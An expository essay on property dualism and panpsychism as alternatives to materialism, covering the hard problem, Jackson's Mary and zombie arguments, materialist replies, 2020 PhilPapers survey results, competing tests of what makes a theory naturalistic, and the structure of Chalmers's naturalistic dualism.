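# Property Dualism and Panpsychism as Naturalistic Alternatives to Materialism

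## Why do some philosophers think consciousness is a problem for materialism?

Property dualism and panpsychism are theories about how conscious experience fits into the natural world. Property dualists hold that experience is a basic, non-physical property of certain physical systems, such as brains. Panpsychists hold that consciousness, or something like it, is basic and present throughout nature, either in the smallest constituents of matter or in the universe as a whole. Defenders of both reject materialism (also called physicalism), the view that everything concrete is physical or follows necessarily from the physical. Hedda Hassel Mørch, who has written an introduction to non-physicalist theories, reports that most contemporary philosophers take consciousness to be purely physical, but a significant minority do not.

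The minority's case depends on a sense of the word "conscious" that comes from Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1974 that there is something it is like to be a conscious organism. In this sense, a state is a conscious experience if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when one feels a sharp pain, sees a vivid green, or thinks that one is late for a train. Philosophers call the felt quality of such a state, such as the hurtfulness of the pain, a phenomenal property. People also often use "conscious" to mean awake, attentive, or able to report what is going on in one's own mind, but the minority's case does not concern those senses.

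### What materialists are committed to

Materialists can accept that the world contains kangaroos, inflation and thunderstorms, none of which appears in a physics textbook. They deny only that such things are fundamental. Something is fundamental if it does not consist of, reduce to or follow necessarily from anything else. A kangaroo consists of particles, and once those particles are in place, the kangaroo exists too.

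Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when two situations cannot differ in the first without differing in the second. David Lewis's formula, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*, is "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort". Supervenience comes in two strengths, and most of the dispute over consciousness is about which one applies.

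Logical supervenience is the stronger kind because it holds in every possible world, including worlds with other laws of nature. Gertler uses water as an example in *Dualism*. Lukewarm water takes the shape of its glass, while an ice cube keeps its own shape. Chemists explain the difference by the make-up of H2O molecules, their uneven charge, and the effect of temperature on the bonds between them. Someone who knew all this, and the corresponding facts about the glass, could deduce how the water would behave without ever having seen any, so no possible world has the same molecular facts but different behaviour.

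Natural supervenience holds only given our world's laws. Chalmers illustrates it in *The Conscious Mind* with one mole of an ideal gas, whose temperature and volume determine its pressure by the law pV = KT. The constant K could have been larger or smaller, in which case the same temperature and volume would go with a different pressure. Chalmers deliberately leaves the laws out of the base in this example. He remarks that, with the possible exception of consciousness, it is hard to find anything that depends on the complete set of physical facts in this merely natural way.

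Chalmers borrows an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke to illustrate the difference. Suppose God creates all the physical facts of our world. Those facts settle the biological facts, so God has nothing more to do to make the kangaroos alive. Where the dependence is merely natural, God must also lay down a law linking the one set of facts to the other. Materialism, on Chalmers's definition, is the claim that God would have needed no such further laws, so any possible world physically identical to ours contains everything ours does. Such a world could also contain extra things, such as angels, without making materialism false of our world. Property dualists think God would have needed further laws to tie brain states to experiences.

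### The easy problems and the hard problem

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave the worry its best-known form in the 1990s. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, he separates several questions that are all called problems of consciousness. Some are about how a brain discriminates between stimuli and reacts to them, integrates information, focuses attention, controls behaviour and reports on its own states, or about what distinguishes waking from sleep. He calls these the easy problems because we know what an answer would look like, although he expected the details to take a century or two. Each concerns a function, meaning a job that something does in producing behaviour, and we explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained the gene this way, by finding that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information. Someone who accepted that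 account but still asked why DNA is a gene would have misunderstood the word "gene".

The hard problem is to explain why any of this functioning comes with experience. Suppose neuroscientists had a complete account of how light on the retina leads a person to sort tomatoes from limes and say "red". One could still ask, without misunderstanding the account, why the process feels like anything. Chalmers applied this question to the theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had proposed that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cortex bind information together, such as the colour and shape of one object. Even if they were right, this would explain binding but not why the bound information is felt. Likewise, Bernard Baars's global workspace theory holds that the contents of consciousness are those broadcast to the whole cognitive system, but one can still ask why broadcasting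 should feel like something.

This rests on the claim that physical explanations describe only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged, how they relate, and how they change over time. In the water case, the chemist describes the composition of molecules, the layout of charge and the forces between them, and these facts settle how the liquid moves. The physicist explains charge itself by giving the laws that charged things obey, which is more dynamics. A deeper theory would also describe only structure and dynamics. If string theory turned out to be true, Gertler notes, vibrating strings would play the roles that physicists now assign to mass, charge and spin, and a role is again a matter of structure and dynamics. According to the argument, such facts entail only further facts about structure and dynamics. They settle what a pain does but, on the dualist's view, leave open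 how it feels.

The premise is strong because it concerns the form of all physical science, present and future. No experiment could establish it, so the philosophers who rely on it arrive at it by reflecting on what physicists do. Gertler concedes this, and adds that materialists make an equally untestable assumption, that structure and dynamics are all there is to physical things.

### Mary and the zombies

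Two thought experiments turn the hard problem into arguments against materialism. Frank Jackson published the first, the knowledge argument, in 1982. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned, from a black-and-white television, every physical fact about colour vision. One day she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. The argument runs:

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows all the physical facts.
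2. On leaving, she learns a fact she did not know: what it is like to see red.
3. So nobody can deduce what it is like to see red from the physical facts alone.
4. If nobody can deduce a fact from the physical facts, the physical facts do not necessitate it.
5. Materialism is true only if the physical facts necessitate every fact. So materialism is false.

The idea predates the story of Mary. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical powers who knows all about the atoms in ammonia but still cannot predict its smell. The Norwegian scientist Knut Nordby was close to Mary's situation in real life, since he worked on the physiology of colour vision but his retinas lacked the cone cells needed to see colour.

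The second argument uses zombies, which Robert Kirk's *Zombies*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines as creatures exactly like us in every physical respect but with no conscious experience. They behave as we do, but there is nothing it is like to be one. The argument depends on whether zombies are possible in the widest sense. Hardly anybody thinks they exist, and dualists usually agree that the laws of nature rule them out.

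1. A zombie, a complete physical duplicate of a conscious person without any experience, is conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If they are possible, the physical facts do not necessitate consciousness.
4. So materialism is false.

Both arguments make the same leap, from premises about what people can know, deduce or imagine to claims about what the world is like. It happens at step 4 of the Mary argument and step 2 of the zombie argument. Chalmers (2003), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, describes it as a move from an epistemic gap, a gap in knowledge, to an ontological gap, a gap in reality. According to Gertler, the leap assumes that there are no brute necessities, meaning connections that could not have been otherwise but that no reasoner, however well informed, could work out.

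The zombie argument depends heavily on what "conceivable" means. Kirk points out that if a person can conceive of anything whose concepts can be mastered separately, then a rational value for pi is conceivable, though it is impossible. He adopts a stricter standard, on which a situation is conceivable if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. A stricter standard makes it safer to infer that zombies are possible, but harder to show that they are conceivable. Chalmers argues that they are, partly by imagining a crowd of tiny people with phones who take over the work of someone's neurons, one person per neuron. It seems an open question whether the resulting system would be conscious. If it is, Chalmers asks why the question should be settled when neurons do the same job.

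### Two ways for a materialist to reply

Some materialists deny the gap, holding that anyone who fully grasped the physical facts would see that nothing was left over. Chalmers calls them type-A materialists, and Daniel Dennett is the best known. Dennett argues that people who claim to conceive of zombies have not imagined them in enough detail and are only picturing something vaguely robotic. He also suggests that if Mary were shown a blue banana on the day of her release, she might consult a scan of her own brain, recognise the pattern that goes with blue, and realise that the banana was the wrong colour. Readers who are sure that Mary learns something may have underestimated what knowing everything physical would involve.

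Others in this camp accept that Mary gains something but deny that it is a fact. According to the ability hypothesis, she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red. Torin Alter, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, records the standard objection that Mary can now think "if seeing red is like this, then it is not like that", and an ability alone cannot be the content of an if-clause.

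Jackson himself later became a materialist. He wrote in *Postscript on Qualia* that, in our world at least, one could in principle deduce the redness of red from enough physical information. In a 2003 paper, excerpted in the University at Buffalo's *Jackson quotes* (2009), he argued that to have an experience is to represent the world as being a certain way, so Mary on her release enters a new kind of representing state and mistakes this for a discovery. Chalmers thinks arguments of this type rely on an ambiguity in "representing." If representing red means responding to it suitably, science can explain it, but the explanation leaves out the feel. If it means having an experience as of red, the feel is included but still unexplained.

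Chalmers's broader complaint is that type-A materialists deny the obvious. They often compare their opponents with the vitalists, who thought that life needed a non-physical ingredient. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted that any mechanism could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, so once biologists found the mechanisms, nothing remained to explain. This is a fair answer to the analogy, but it does not settle the dispute. Chalmers admits that the two sides usually end up with conflicting intuitions about whether there is anything to explain beyond functions.

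Materialists of the second sort, called type B, accept the gap but deny that it shows anything about reality. They appeal to Kripke's work on necessity. Scientists had to discover by experiment that water is H2O, because analysing the word "water" could not have revealed it. Yet if Kripke is right, water could not have been anything else, since a liquid with a different composition would not be water. Type-B materialists suggest that pain and some brain state may likewise be one thing under two concepts. On this view, Mary comes to know an old fact in a new way, and zombies are conceivable but impossible, just as water without H2O is.

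Jackson, before he became a materialist, had an answer to the comparison with water, and Chalmers developed a similar one. We cannot deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H2O does. But we can if we add that H2O is the clear, nearly tasteless stuff that fills the lakes and that people call "water", so a fuller physical description closes the gap. Mary already has the complete physical description, yet she cannot deduce what seeing red is like. A type-B materialist therefore has to accept a connection between brain and experience that no one can derive from anything more basic. Chalmers argues that everywhere else in science such a connection counts as a basic law, and that a basic law links two distinct things.

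Some type-B materialists, such as David Papineau, respond that identities need no explanation, so if pain is a brain state, there is no further question of why it is. Others, including Brian Loar, trace the gap to peculiarities of the concepts people use for their own experiences, which would make consciousness look like an exception even if it were entirely physical. The second response seems stronger because it explains why the water comparison fails where it does, but it also concedes the dualist's starting point, that the case is unique.

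Brain research will not settle the dispute between type-B materialists and property dualists. Suppose scientists found that one pattern of neural activity perfectly matched pain in every creature they tested. A type-B materialist would conclude that the pattern is pain, or that it guarantees pain in every possible world where it occurs. A property dualist would conclude that a law of nature connects the two. Gertler observes that the two sides disagree about what is possible, which experiments can't resolve because they show only what is actual.

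### Two kinds of dualism, and causal closure

Someone persuaded by these arguments need not believe in souls. René Descartes, the classic substance dualist, believed in souls and took mind and body to be two distinct things, each able to exist without the other. Property dualists think there is only one thing, the living body with its brain, and that it has two basic kinds of property. The same brain has a mass and a pattern of electrical activity, and it also has experiences with phenomenal properties. Gertler writes that most contemporary arguments for dualism aim only to establish property dualism and do not rely on theology.

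The two dualisms also tend to go with different accounts of behaviour. Descartes thought that no mechanism could produce creative speech, so a human body without its mind would visibly malfunction. This ruled out zombies, which behave exactly as we do but lack consciousness. Zombies became thinkable only after nineteenth-century scientists came to suspect that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, a claim philosophers call causal closure. When a hand jerks back from a stove, for example, nerve signals and muscle contractions are enough to move it. Closure does not prove materialism, because non-physical things might exist without being needed to cause physical events. T. H. Huxley accepted this view when he described human beings as conscious automata. But closure makes it hard to see what a non-physical pain could contribute to the hand's movement, so critics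 of dualism regard it as their best argument.

### How many philosophers hold each view

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world 100 questions, and 1,785 completed the survey. On the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned toward physicalism and 32.1 per cent toward non-physicalism, while the rest gave some other answer. About a thousand respondents also answered a separate question about consciousness, which offered more specific options and let them choose more than one.

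| View of consciousness | What its holders think | Accept or lean toward |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Experiences are states that play certain causal roles | 33.0% |
| Dualism | Experiences are non-physical | 22.0% |
| Identity theory | Experiences are brain states | 13.3% |
| Panpsychism | Consciousness is basic and found throughout nature | 7.5% |
| Eliminativism | There is no consciousness in the "what it is like" sense | 4.5% |
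| Other | | 22.7% |

The dualism figure includes people who believe in souls as well as property dualists, so it is only an upper limit on the share of property dualists. It is probably also too high because of who chose to respond. Fewer than a quarter of the 7,685 philosophers invited took part, and the participants who answered optional questions were not a random sample of all participants. After Bourget and Chalmers adjusted for this and for gender and specialism, dualism fell from 19.4 to 15.1 per cent and panpsychism rose from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent, as shares of a total that includes people who skipped the question.

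Among respondents, 62.4 per cent said there is a hard problem of consciousness and 29.8 per cent said there is not. When asked about zombies, 16.4 per cent called them inconceivable, 24.4 per cent thought them possible, and the largest group, 36.5 per cent, gave the type-B answer that they are conceivable but impossible.

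## What makes a theory naturalistic, and what would make it supernatural?

Chalmers calls his position naturalistic dualism, and panpsychists usually insist that the consciousness they believe in is part of nature. Whether these views count as naturalistic depends on what the word means. In its broadest form, naturalism is the view that the natural world is all there is. Taliaferro (2023), in *Theology and Naturalism*, lists God, immaterial souls, angels, demons and ghosts among the things naturalists deny. The list fits ordinary usage fairly well, but it leaves open what these things have in common, and so whether a basic, non-physical pain belongs with them.

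David Papineau writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Naturalism* (2007) that the word has "no very precise meaning" and that trying to settle on an official one would be fruitless. Few philosophers want to call themselves non-naturalists, so those with weak naturalist commitments define the term loosely and those with strong ones define it strictly. Papineau's *Notes to Naturalism* place Chalmers among the philosophers who use it loosely. Thomas Raleigh writes in *The Emptiness of Naturalism* that almost everyone in philosophy regards their own theory as naturalistically acceptable. A philosopher's use of the label is therefore weak evidence about their theory. The reasons behind it matter more, and five of them can serve as tests.

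### Laws, methods and a single world

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers calls his dualism naturalistic because it derives everything from "a network of basic properties and laws" and conflicts with nothing that scientists have found. His model is James Clerk Maxwell. After physicists had failed to explain electricity and magnetism as mechanical interactions of matter, Maxwell took electromagnetic phenomena as basic and introduced new laws for them. Chalmers wants to expand our picture of nature in the same way to include consciousness, by adding experience to the list of basic features and adding laws that link it to physical processes.

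This law test has a precedent in the history that Papineau tells in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The mechanical philosophers of the early seventeenth century held that matter changes its motion only when other matter hits it, so a non-material mind could not move a body. Newton's early followers accepted mental and vital forces alongside gravity and magnetism, and nothing in their physics stopped a mental force from arising spontaneously. After physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, any mental or vital force had to obey strict laws, because one that arose at random might add energy to the world. Many scientists still believed in such forces. Papineau describes the resulting outlook as a kind of naturalism that falls short of physicalism. Chalmers's theory resembles it, except that the mental and vital forces moved matter, while experiences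 in his theory need not.

Gertler accepts the appeal to laws but adds a second test, about method. On her account, naturalistic dualists hold that researchers should study consciousness as they study other things, by collecting, analysing and systematising empirical data. Paul Horwich, whom Raleigh quotes, defends a similar idea, which he calls "anti-supernaturalism". He holds that "science rules" wherever phenomena are related in space, time, causation and explanation.

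Whether a theory counts as naturalistic depends largely on what counts as a scientific method. Gertler calls a method objective if different researchers could in principle use it on the same phenomenon and get the same result. Introspection is not objective in this sense, because only the person in pain can introspect that pain. The philosopher Robert Audi, whom Raleigh also quotes, lists publicity among the usual criteria for scientific acceptability, along with testability and a basis in experience. If Audi's list is applied strictly, dualists' own view puts experience beyond science, since they hold that no purely objective method could fully capture it.

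Gertler replies that working scientists are not so strict. Psychologists rely on people's reports of their experiences, and medical researchers ask patients about the kind and severity of their pain. Researchers might one day be able to tell from a brain scan that someone feels a tickle, but only because earlier subjects had said when they felt one. This seems right as a description of practice, so property dualists can pass the method test if first-person reports count as data. Excluding those reports would make much of psychology fail the test too.

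According to Raleigh, people who use the word "naturalism" often have a spatial picture in mind, in which nature is a single domain, connected in space and causally complete, and anything supernatural belongs to some other domain, such as heaven or a spirit realm. Buckareff (2023) relies on a related thought in *Should panpsychists be supernaturalists?*, where he answers the theologian Joanna Leidenhag's argument that panpsychists should become theists. He writes that a naturalist takes the universe to be all there is, while a supernaturalist thinks the world includes something more. He counts Chalmers's theory as naturalistic because everything in it is a constituent of the universe. Papineau has used this single-world test to exclude David Lewis's possible worlds, which Lewis believed are as real and concrete as ours. Nothing in them has any spatial, temporal or causal connection with us,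 and for Papineau that alone means a naturalist can't accept them.

### Minds and purposes at the bottom of things

The three tests so far ignore what a thing is like in itself, and the writer Richard Carrier thinks this makes them inadequate. He began work on his own test in 2003 and wrote his fullest account of it in 2007, in reaction to an American court case over the teaching of intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of a designer. The judge followed an earlier decision in treating supernatural intervention as something nobody can test. Carrier objects that people don't use the word "supernatural" this way. If someone acquired the powers of a Jedi and moved objects by will alone, scientists could easily measure the effects, yet everyone would call the power supernatural. The mechanics underlying quantum phenomena, on the other hand, might be impossible to observe,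 but no one would call them supernatural for that reason.

Carrier looks instead at whether minds are basic. Naturalism is true, he says, if every mental thing is "entirely caused by fundamentally nonmental things" and depends entirely on them for its existence. Suppose scientists detected something leaving the body at death and found that it carried the dead person's thoughts. However strange, it would be a natural object if it thought by means of interacting particles, as a brain does, but supernatural if it had no working parts and simply had the power to think.

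In *Excluding the Supernatural*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says the best definition of the supernatural he has heard is in terms of "ontologically basic mental things", meaning minds or mental features that do not consist of anything simpler and non-mental. His example is a dryad, a tree spirit who appears and talks about protecting her tree. If a microscope showed that she was made of parts like quarks and electrons, she would count as part of the natural world. Likewise, differential equations for water running downhill are a natural explanation, but saying that the water wants to be lower is not.

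Carrier's wording is ambiguous in a way that matters for property dualism. He says naturalists take all mental things to be caused by non-mental things, and he presents supernaturalism as the opposite view, that some mental things "cannot be reduced to nonmental things". But a mental thing could have wholly non-mental causes and still be irreducible. On Chalmers's theory, pain is like this. A brain state gives rise to the pain in accordance with a psychophysical law, a basic law stating which physical states come with which experiences. Yet the pain does not consist of brain activity, and brain activity does not necessitate it. The pain is therefore natural if the test is about causes, but supernatural if the test is about reduction.

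It seems a stretch to close the gap by saying that the pain is not *entirely* caused by non-mental things, on the grounds that the psychophysical law, which is about experience, plays a part. When a spark ignites a gas, we usually list the spark and the gas as the causes, not the laws of chemistry. Even if we counted laws as causes, a law about minds is not itself a mind.

Most of Carrier's examples rely on reduction. He counts a being as supernatural if it has any mental property that no non-mental mechanism explains, and a soul as supernatural if thought is one of its innate properties. By that reasoning, a brain with an irreducible pain is a supernatural substance too. The ambiguity doesn't help panpsychists, because if an electron's experience is basic, non-mental things neither cause it nor make it up.

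Those who call experience both basic and natural can appeal to Galen Strawson, a panpsychist whose views Buckareff discusses. He holds that experience is the most certainly known natural fact and that real naturalism starts from it. On this view, Carrier has things backwards when he requires a successful reduction before we can call experience natural. Excluding basic mentality from the natural may also be unfair. Barbara Montero, Papineau and Jessica Wilson define the *physical* by much the same exclusion. If naturalists adopt it as well, a naturalistic alternative to materialism becomes impossible by definition, which settles in advance what arguments such as Mary's and the zombies were meant to contest.

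The philosopher Stephen Maitzen (2018), in *The Problem of Magic*, proposes a fifth test, which has the same form as Carrier's but refers to purposes instead of the mental. He thinks that the line between mental and non-mental is about as contentious as naturalism itself, that causation is contentious too, and that purpose is a clearer notion than either. He defines naturalism as the view that anything with a purpose arises from, and consists of, things that have none. He sums this up as "Purposes don't go all the way down." For example, a woman who walks to a well has a purpose, but the neurons that realise it do not. Maitzen uses this definition to argue that supernatural things would put our ability to understand the universe at risk, even if no miracle ever happened. Theologians such as Bernard Lonergan, by contrast, took that ability as evidence for God.

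Carrier has accepted Maitzen's version and says that it is essentially what he always meant. But the two versions can give different results for theories that treat felt qualities as basic. The redness of red is not aimed at anything, so a philosopher could consistently hold that such qualities are basic and that purposes are not. This view would fail Carrier's test, read as a test of reduction, but pass Maitzen's. Pain is harder to classify. If being in pain partly consists in wanting it to stop, a basic pain includes a basic aim. A property dualist might answer that wanting is a function, which the brain's mechanisms can perform, and that only the feel is basic. Whether the feel of pain can be separated from the urge to escape it is a question about experience that a definition of naturalism cannot settle.

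### How the tests treat other cases

The tests are easier to judge on cases that have nothing to do with Chalmers. In an example from Gertler, there are non-physical spirits, and people can conjure them in a lawlike way by lighting candles and reciting incantations. Gertler uses the story to show how a thing could arise by law from physical events without being physical, which is how dualists see experience. The case becomes harder if the séance also creates the spirits and keeps them in existence, and if they have thoughts and aims with no mechanism behind them.

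The other cases are electromagnetism before Maxwell found its laws, a vital force found only in living things, a ghost with no parts that occasionally makes itself noticed, and a bodiless god who created the universe and its laws. Carrier's test has two columns, one for each reading.

| Case | Law | Method | One world | Mind caused by non-mind | Mind reducible to non-mind | No basic purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
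| Electromagnetism before Maxwell | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural |
| Vital force | Depends | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Depends |
| Ghost | Depends | Natural | Natural | Supernatural | Supernatural | Supernatural |
| Séance spirits | Natural | Natural | Natural | Natural | Supernatural | Supernatural |
| Creator god | Supernatural | Depends | Depends | Supernatural | Supernatural | Supernatural |

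Electromagnetism passes all of these tests, as it should. But people often take "naturalising" something to mean explaining it in terms of things we already accept, and electromagnetism would have failed that stricter test. Raleigh points out that scientists sometimes have to add something new, and that many serious scientists of Newton's day found his force of gravity too spooky to believe in.

The law test counts spirits as natural if they appear at a séance whenever someone performs the right ritual, because they are then as lawful as magnets. A ghost is natural if it walks the corridor every midnight in accordance with some law, but not if it comes and goes as it pleases. Few people would think that regularity is what separates the natural from the supernatural. Chalmers can consistently reply that a world with lawful spirits would just be a stranger natural world than ours, but this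 shows how little his sense of "naturalistic" rules out.

The method test is even easier to pass, because researchers can study anything that leaves traces. Raleigh mentions the many journals in which believers in ghosts, telepathy and past lives publish statistical tests of their claims. They may be doing bad science, but so were the chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989, and cold fusion is not a supernatural idea. *Williamson on Naturalism*, a philosophy blog post, includes the remark that the scientific spirit is not prejudiced against entities of any sort, however "unnatural". Even claims about a god can pass the test, unless the god leaves no traces. Yudkowsky notes that archaeologists can check the story that God parted the Red Sea by looking for skeletons and armour at the site. The absence of such remains counts against the story, whatever kind of being supposedly parted the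 sea.

The single-world test has the strangest results, and it does not match what people mean by "supernatural". Ghosts, angels and souls are supposed to act on familiar things at least occasionally, so the spirit and physical realms would form one connected world, though with few links between them. Raleigh therefore doubts that the test excludes any of the standard supernatural beings. Yet it seems to exclude the many-worlds interpretation, a serious interpretation of quantum mechanics on which reality contains many branches besides the one we observe.

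Carrier's test works better as a test of reduction than as a test of causes. A test of causes would count the séance spirits as natural, since candles and incantations bring them into being. A test of reduction would count the ghost, the spirits and the god as supernatural, as most people would, but it would also count Chalmers's pains as supernatural. A defender of the test therefore has to either accept the spirits as natural or decide in advance that property dualism isn't naturalistic.

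Maitzen's test also gives the ordinary answer about the ghost, the spirits and the god, and it allows basic feelings to count as natural. But it has odd results of its own. A ghost that felt cold but had no aims would count as natural. A vital force that merely pushes would also count as natural, but one that steers an embryo towards its adult form arguably has a purpose, which would make it supernatural. Some philosophers would reject the test outright. Thomas Nagel, as Buckareff describes him, places purposes within the natural order instead of in a designer outside it, so he would ask why having a purpose makes something supernatural.

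### Is the word empty?

Raleigh concludes from this kind of trouble that philosophers should stop using the word in serious theorising. He asks us to suppose that researchers prove ghosts exist. One theorist says that nature includes ghosts along with animals and galaxies. Another says that reality has two parts, a natural part and a part containing ghosts. Raleigh thinks this disagreement is only about a word. The theorists might also disagree about something substantial, such as whether ghosts consist of known particles or of some new basic stuff, but they can argue about that without mentioning nature.

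Raleigh finds the same pattern with God. Some theists, such as Fiona Ellis, hold that God is part of the natural world, and others, such as Alvin Plantinga, define naturalism as excluding God. Raleigh asks what further theoretical purpose either label serves if God exists. He then turns to Chalmers, who could have called his theory "non-naturalist dualism" without changing any of its claims. Conscious qualities would still be basic in the theory, and opponents would still have the same reasons to doubt it.

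Raleigh's argument is related to Hempel's dilemma. Suppose naturalism is the thesis that only what science recognises exists. If that means today's science, the thesis is almost certainly false, because today's theories are incomplete and probably wrong in ways nobody can foresee. If it means the final, correct science, the thesis is trivial, because it means only that what exists is whatever the true theory includes. The same dilemma applies to claims about method. Nobody should promise to use only today's methods, and a promise to use whatever methods turn out to work is no restriction. Raleigh adds that mathematicians reason without observing anything, and that it is hard to see why their reasoning should count as naturalistic if similar reasoning by metaphysicians does not.

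Hempel's dilemma is only a limited threat to Chalmers. He claims only that his theory is compatible with today's science, not that today's science is complete, and he expects the list of basic things to grow. His difficulty is closer to triviality, as the séance shows. Carrier and Maitzen avoid the dilemma altogether because neither defines nature by what scientists believe at some date. The claim that nothing mental is basic, or that nothing purposeful is, could be true or false whatever physicists decide about particles.

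Raleigh anticipates this. He accepts that one could define naturalism as the absence of basic mental things, but he sees no gain in doing so, since we can state that thesis plainly and avoid arguing over the label. That is reasonable, but he also claims that theories we call supernatural differ from other discredited theories only in how implausible we find them. An example from Carrier suggests otherwise. Some people say that aliens abduct humans, and some Christians say that the abductors are really demons. Both claims are wildly implausible, but only the second is supernatural, and everyone can see this without working out which is less likely. The word "supernatural" does seem to mark a difference in kind, roughly the one Carrier and Maitzen describe, though it is too loose to settle whether a theory of consciousness is respectable.

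### The questions that remain

The disputes over dualism and panpsychism would remain even if everyone stopped using the word "naturalistic", as Raleigh insists. For example, property dualists claim that basic laws link brains to experiences, and we can ask how many such laws there would be, how complex they are, and whether they resemble the known laws of physics. Calling the laws natural doesn't help answer these questions. Lawfulness alone also shows little, since we can imagine spirits that obey laws.

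Someone can believe that experience is a basic feature of the universe with or without believing that goals are too. This difference matters to anyone worried that these theories lead back to religion, because a universe with basic goals is much more like the theist's than one with only basic experience.

For Carrier, a mind that could leave its brain and go on thinking with nothing to sustain it would plainly be supernatural. Chalmers's laws tie experiences to physical states, so his theory gives no support to disembodied minds in our world. But arguments for property dualism treat the connection between brain and experience as contingent, which leaves open whether worlds with different laws might contain such minds.

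The two main defenders of the no-basic-minds test disagree about whether evidence could establish the supernatural. Carrier thinks that science could do so. If wizards' words moved objects and a thorough search found no machinery connecting the words to the movements, insisting on a hidden machine would be as unreasonable as insisting that invisible faeries hold up aeroplanes. Yudkowsky argues that no such evidence could exist, because for every irreducible god there is a possible alien made of ordinary parts who would behave in the same way. He adds that if our brains are reducible, then a reducible system can predict anything we can, so a successful prediction never favours the irreducible hypothesis. The last step looks doubtful, because a brain made of parts can predict what an electron will do, and this gives us no reason to think that electrons have parts.

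Neither argument applies easily to experience, because a materialist and a property dualist can agree about everything a person in pain does, and their dispute is not usually about unexplained behaviour. Raleigh offers a more useful way of putting the problem for any proposed basic addition to the world. If the addition has effects that nothing else produces, we should find events that known physical causes cannot explain. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin says there is "not a scintilla of evidence" for novel behaviour of this kind in complex physical systems, while Alin Cucu, who defends interactionist dualism, claims that certain brain events are examples. If the addition has no effects of its own, it is unclear how anyone could know about it. Raleigh notes that Chalmers, in a 2003 paper, gives an unorthodox account of how a belief about one's own pain can be justified even if the pain has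 no effect on the belief.

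## How does Chalmers's property dualism work?

The first part of Chalmers's theory claims that experience is basic and that laws of nature tie it to physical processes. The second part proposes what those laws might be. Chalmers is far surer of the first part than of the second. He set out both in the article *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995) and more fully in the book *The Conscious Mind* (1996).

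### What the theory adds and what it leaves alone

Chalmers proposes to treat experience and its psychophysical laws as basic, as physicists treat mass and space-time. Physicists do not explain mass or space-time in terms of anything simpler, but they state the laws that relate them to each other and use those laws to explain much else. A theory of this kind would not explain why there is any experience at all. Physics does not explain why there is any matter either, and this is not usually considered a flaw.

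Chalmers allows that the basic property he adds might be an unfamiliar "protophenomenal" one, which is not itself felt but gives rise to feeling when combined with others of its kind. He finds it hard to imagine what such a property would be like, and mostly writes as if experience itself were basic.

Chalmers's property dualism leaves physics and evolutionary biology unchanged. He accepts causal closure, so he expects neuroscientists to explain all of our behaviour without mentioning experience. In his view the psychophysical laws have held since the beginning of the universe, so nothing new had to enter nature when the first conscious animals appeared. Experience first arose when a physical system met the conditions in those laws. Natural selection could not have favoured conscious creatures over zombies, because a zombie would leave just as many offspring.

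The comparison with Maxwell helps Chalmers answer two objections. The first is that materialism is simpler. He agrees, but the mechanical picture of the world was also simpler than Maxwell's, and physicists gave it up. The second is that nobody can say how a brain state produces an experience. Newton's opponents similarly asked how one body could pull on another far away, and physicists came to accept the law of gravitation without a further explanation.

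The comparison with electromagnetism is limited because Maxwell's laws explained events that anyone could observe, such as charges pushing and pulling on things. Psychophysical laws would explain nothing that an outside observer could see, since physics already covers all of that. Our only reason for adding experience to the list of basic things is that each of us knows from our own case that it exists. The history of electromagnetism shows that the list can grow, but only arguments like those about Mary and the zombies could show that experience must be added to it.

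### Looking for laws without a way to measure experience

Nobody can observe another person's experience directly, which makes psychophysical laws hard to find. Chalmers suggests that researchers start with their own case, where they know both what they are feeling and something about the processes in their brains. Other people's reports add evidence, though he admits that nobody can prove these reports are mostly accurate.

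This evidence is compatible with some very strange theories, for example that only one person is conscious, or that people are conscious only in odd-numbered years. Chalmers rejects these as needlessly arbitrary, just as we reject the idea that the world began fifty years ago with its fossils and memories already in place. He concedes that a theory resting so heavily on simplicity and plausibility will always be more speculative than most science.

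Chalmers expects the search for psychophysical laws to progress as physics did, where the laws of heat came before the deeper laws about molecules that explain them. He hopes it will eventually produce basic laws short enough to print on a T-shirt. Two of the three principles he proposes, structural coherence and organizational invariance, are high-level regularities like the early laws of heat. The third, the double-aspect principle, concerns information and is the only candidate for a basic law.

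### Structural coherence

Chalmers uses "awareness" in a special sense that does not involve feeling. A creature is aware of something if the information is directly available to guide a wide range of its behaviour, including speech if it can speak. According to the principle of structural coherence, experience and awareness always go together, and their structures match. If you see a large red patch beside a small yellow one, you can point to the patches, compare their sizes and describe their positions, so your brain must represent all of these details. Their intensities also match, since a severe pain takes over more of a person's thought and action than a mild one.

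Blindsight seems to be a counterexample to Chalmers's claim that consciousness and awareness go together. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when researchers make them guess whether a light there is red or green, they are right far more often than wrong. They seem to have the information without the experience. Chalmers replies that they can use the information only when prompted, so it is not directly available and they lack awareness in his sense too.

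The philosopher Ned Block offers an opposite case, in which someone suddenly notices that a drill has been running outside for some time. Block thinks the person experienced the noise before having access to it. Chalmers answers that the information was available all along, and the person hadn't used it.

These replies are reasonable, but they show how hard it would be to refute the principle. We decide whether a patient has an experience largely by what the patient can say and do, and awareness is also a matter of what people can say and do. Chalmers acknowledges this, and says that such cases can only support or refine the principle. The principle therefore works partly as a rule for interpreting evidence, which makes its success in these cases less impressive.

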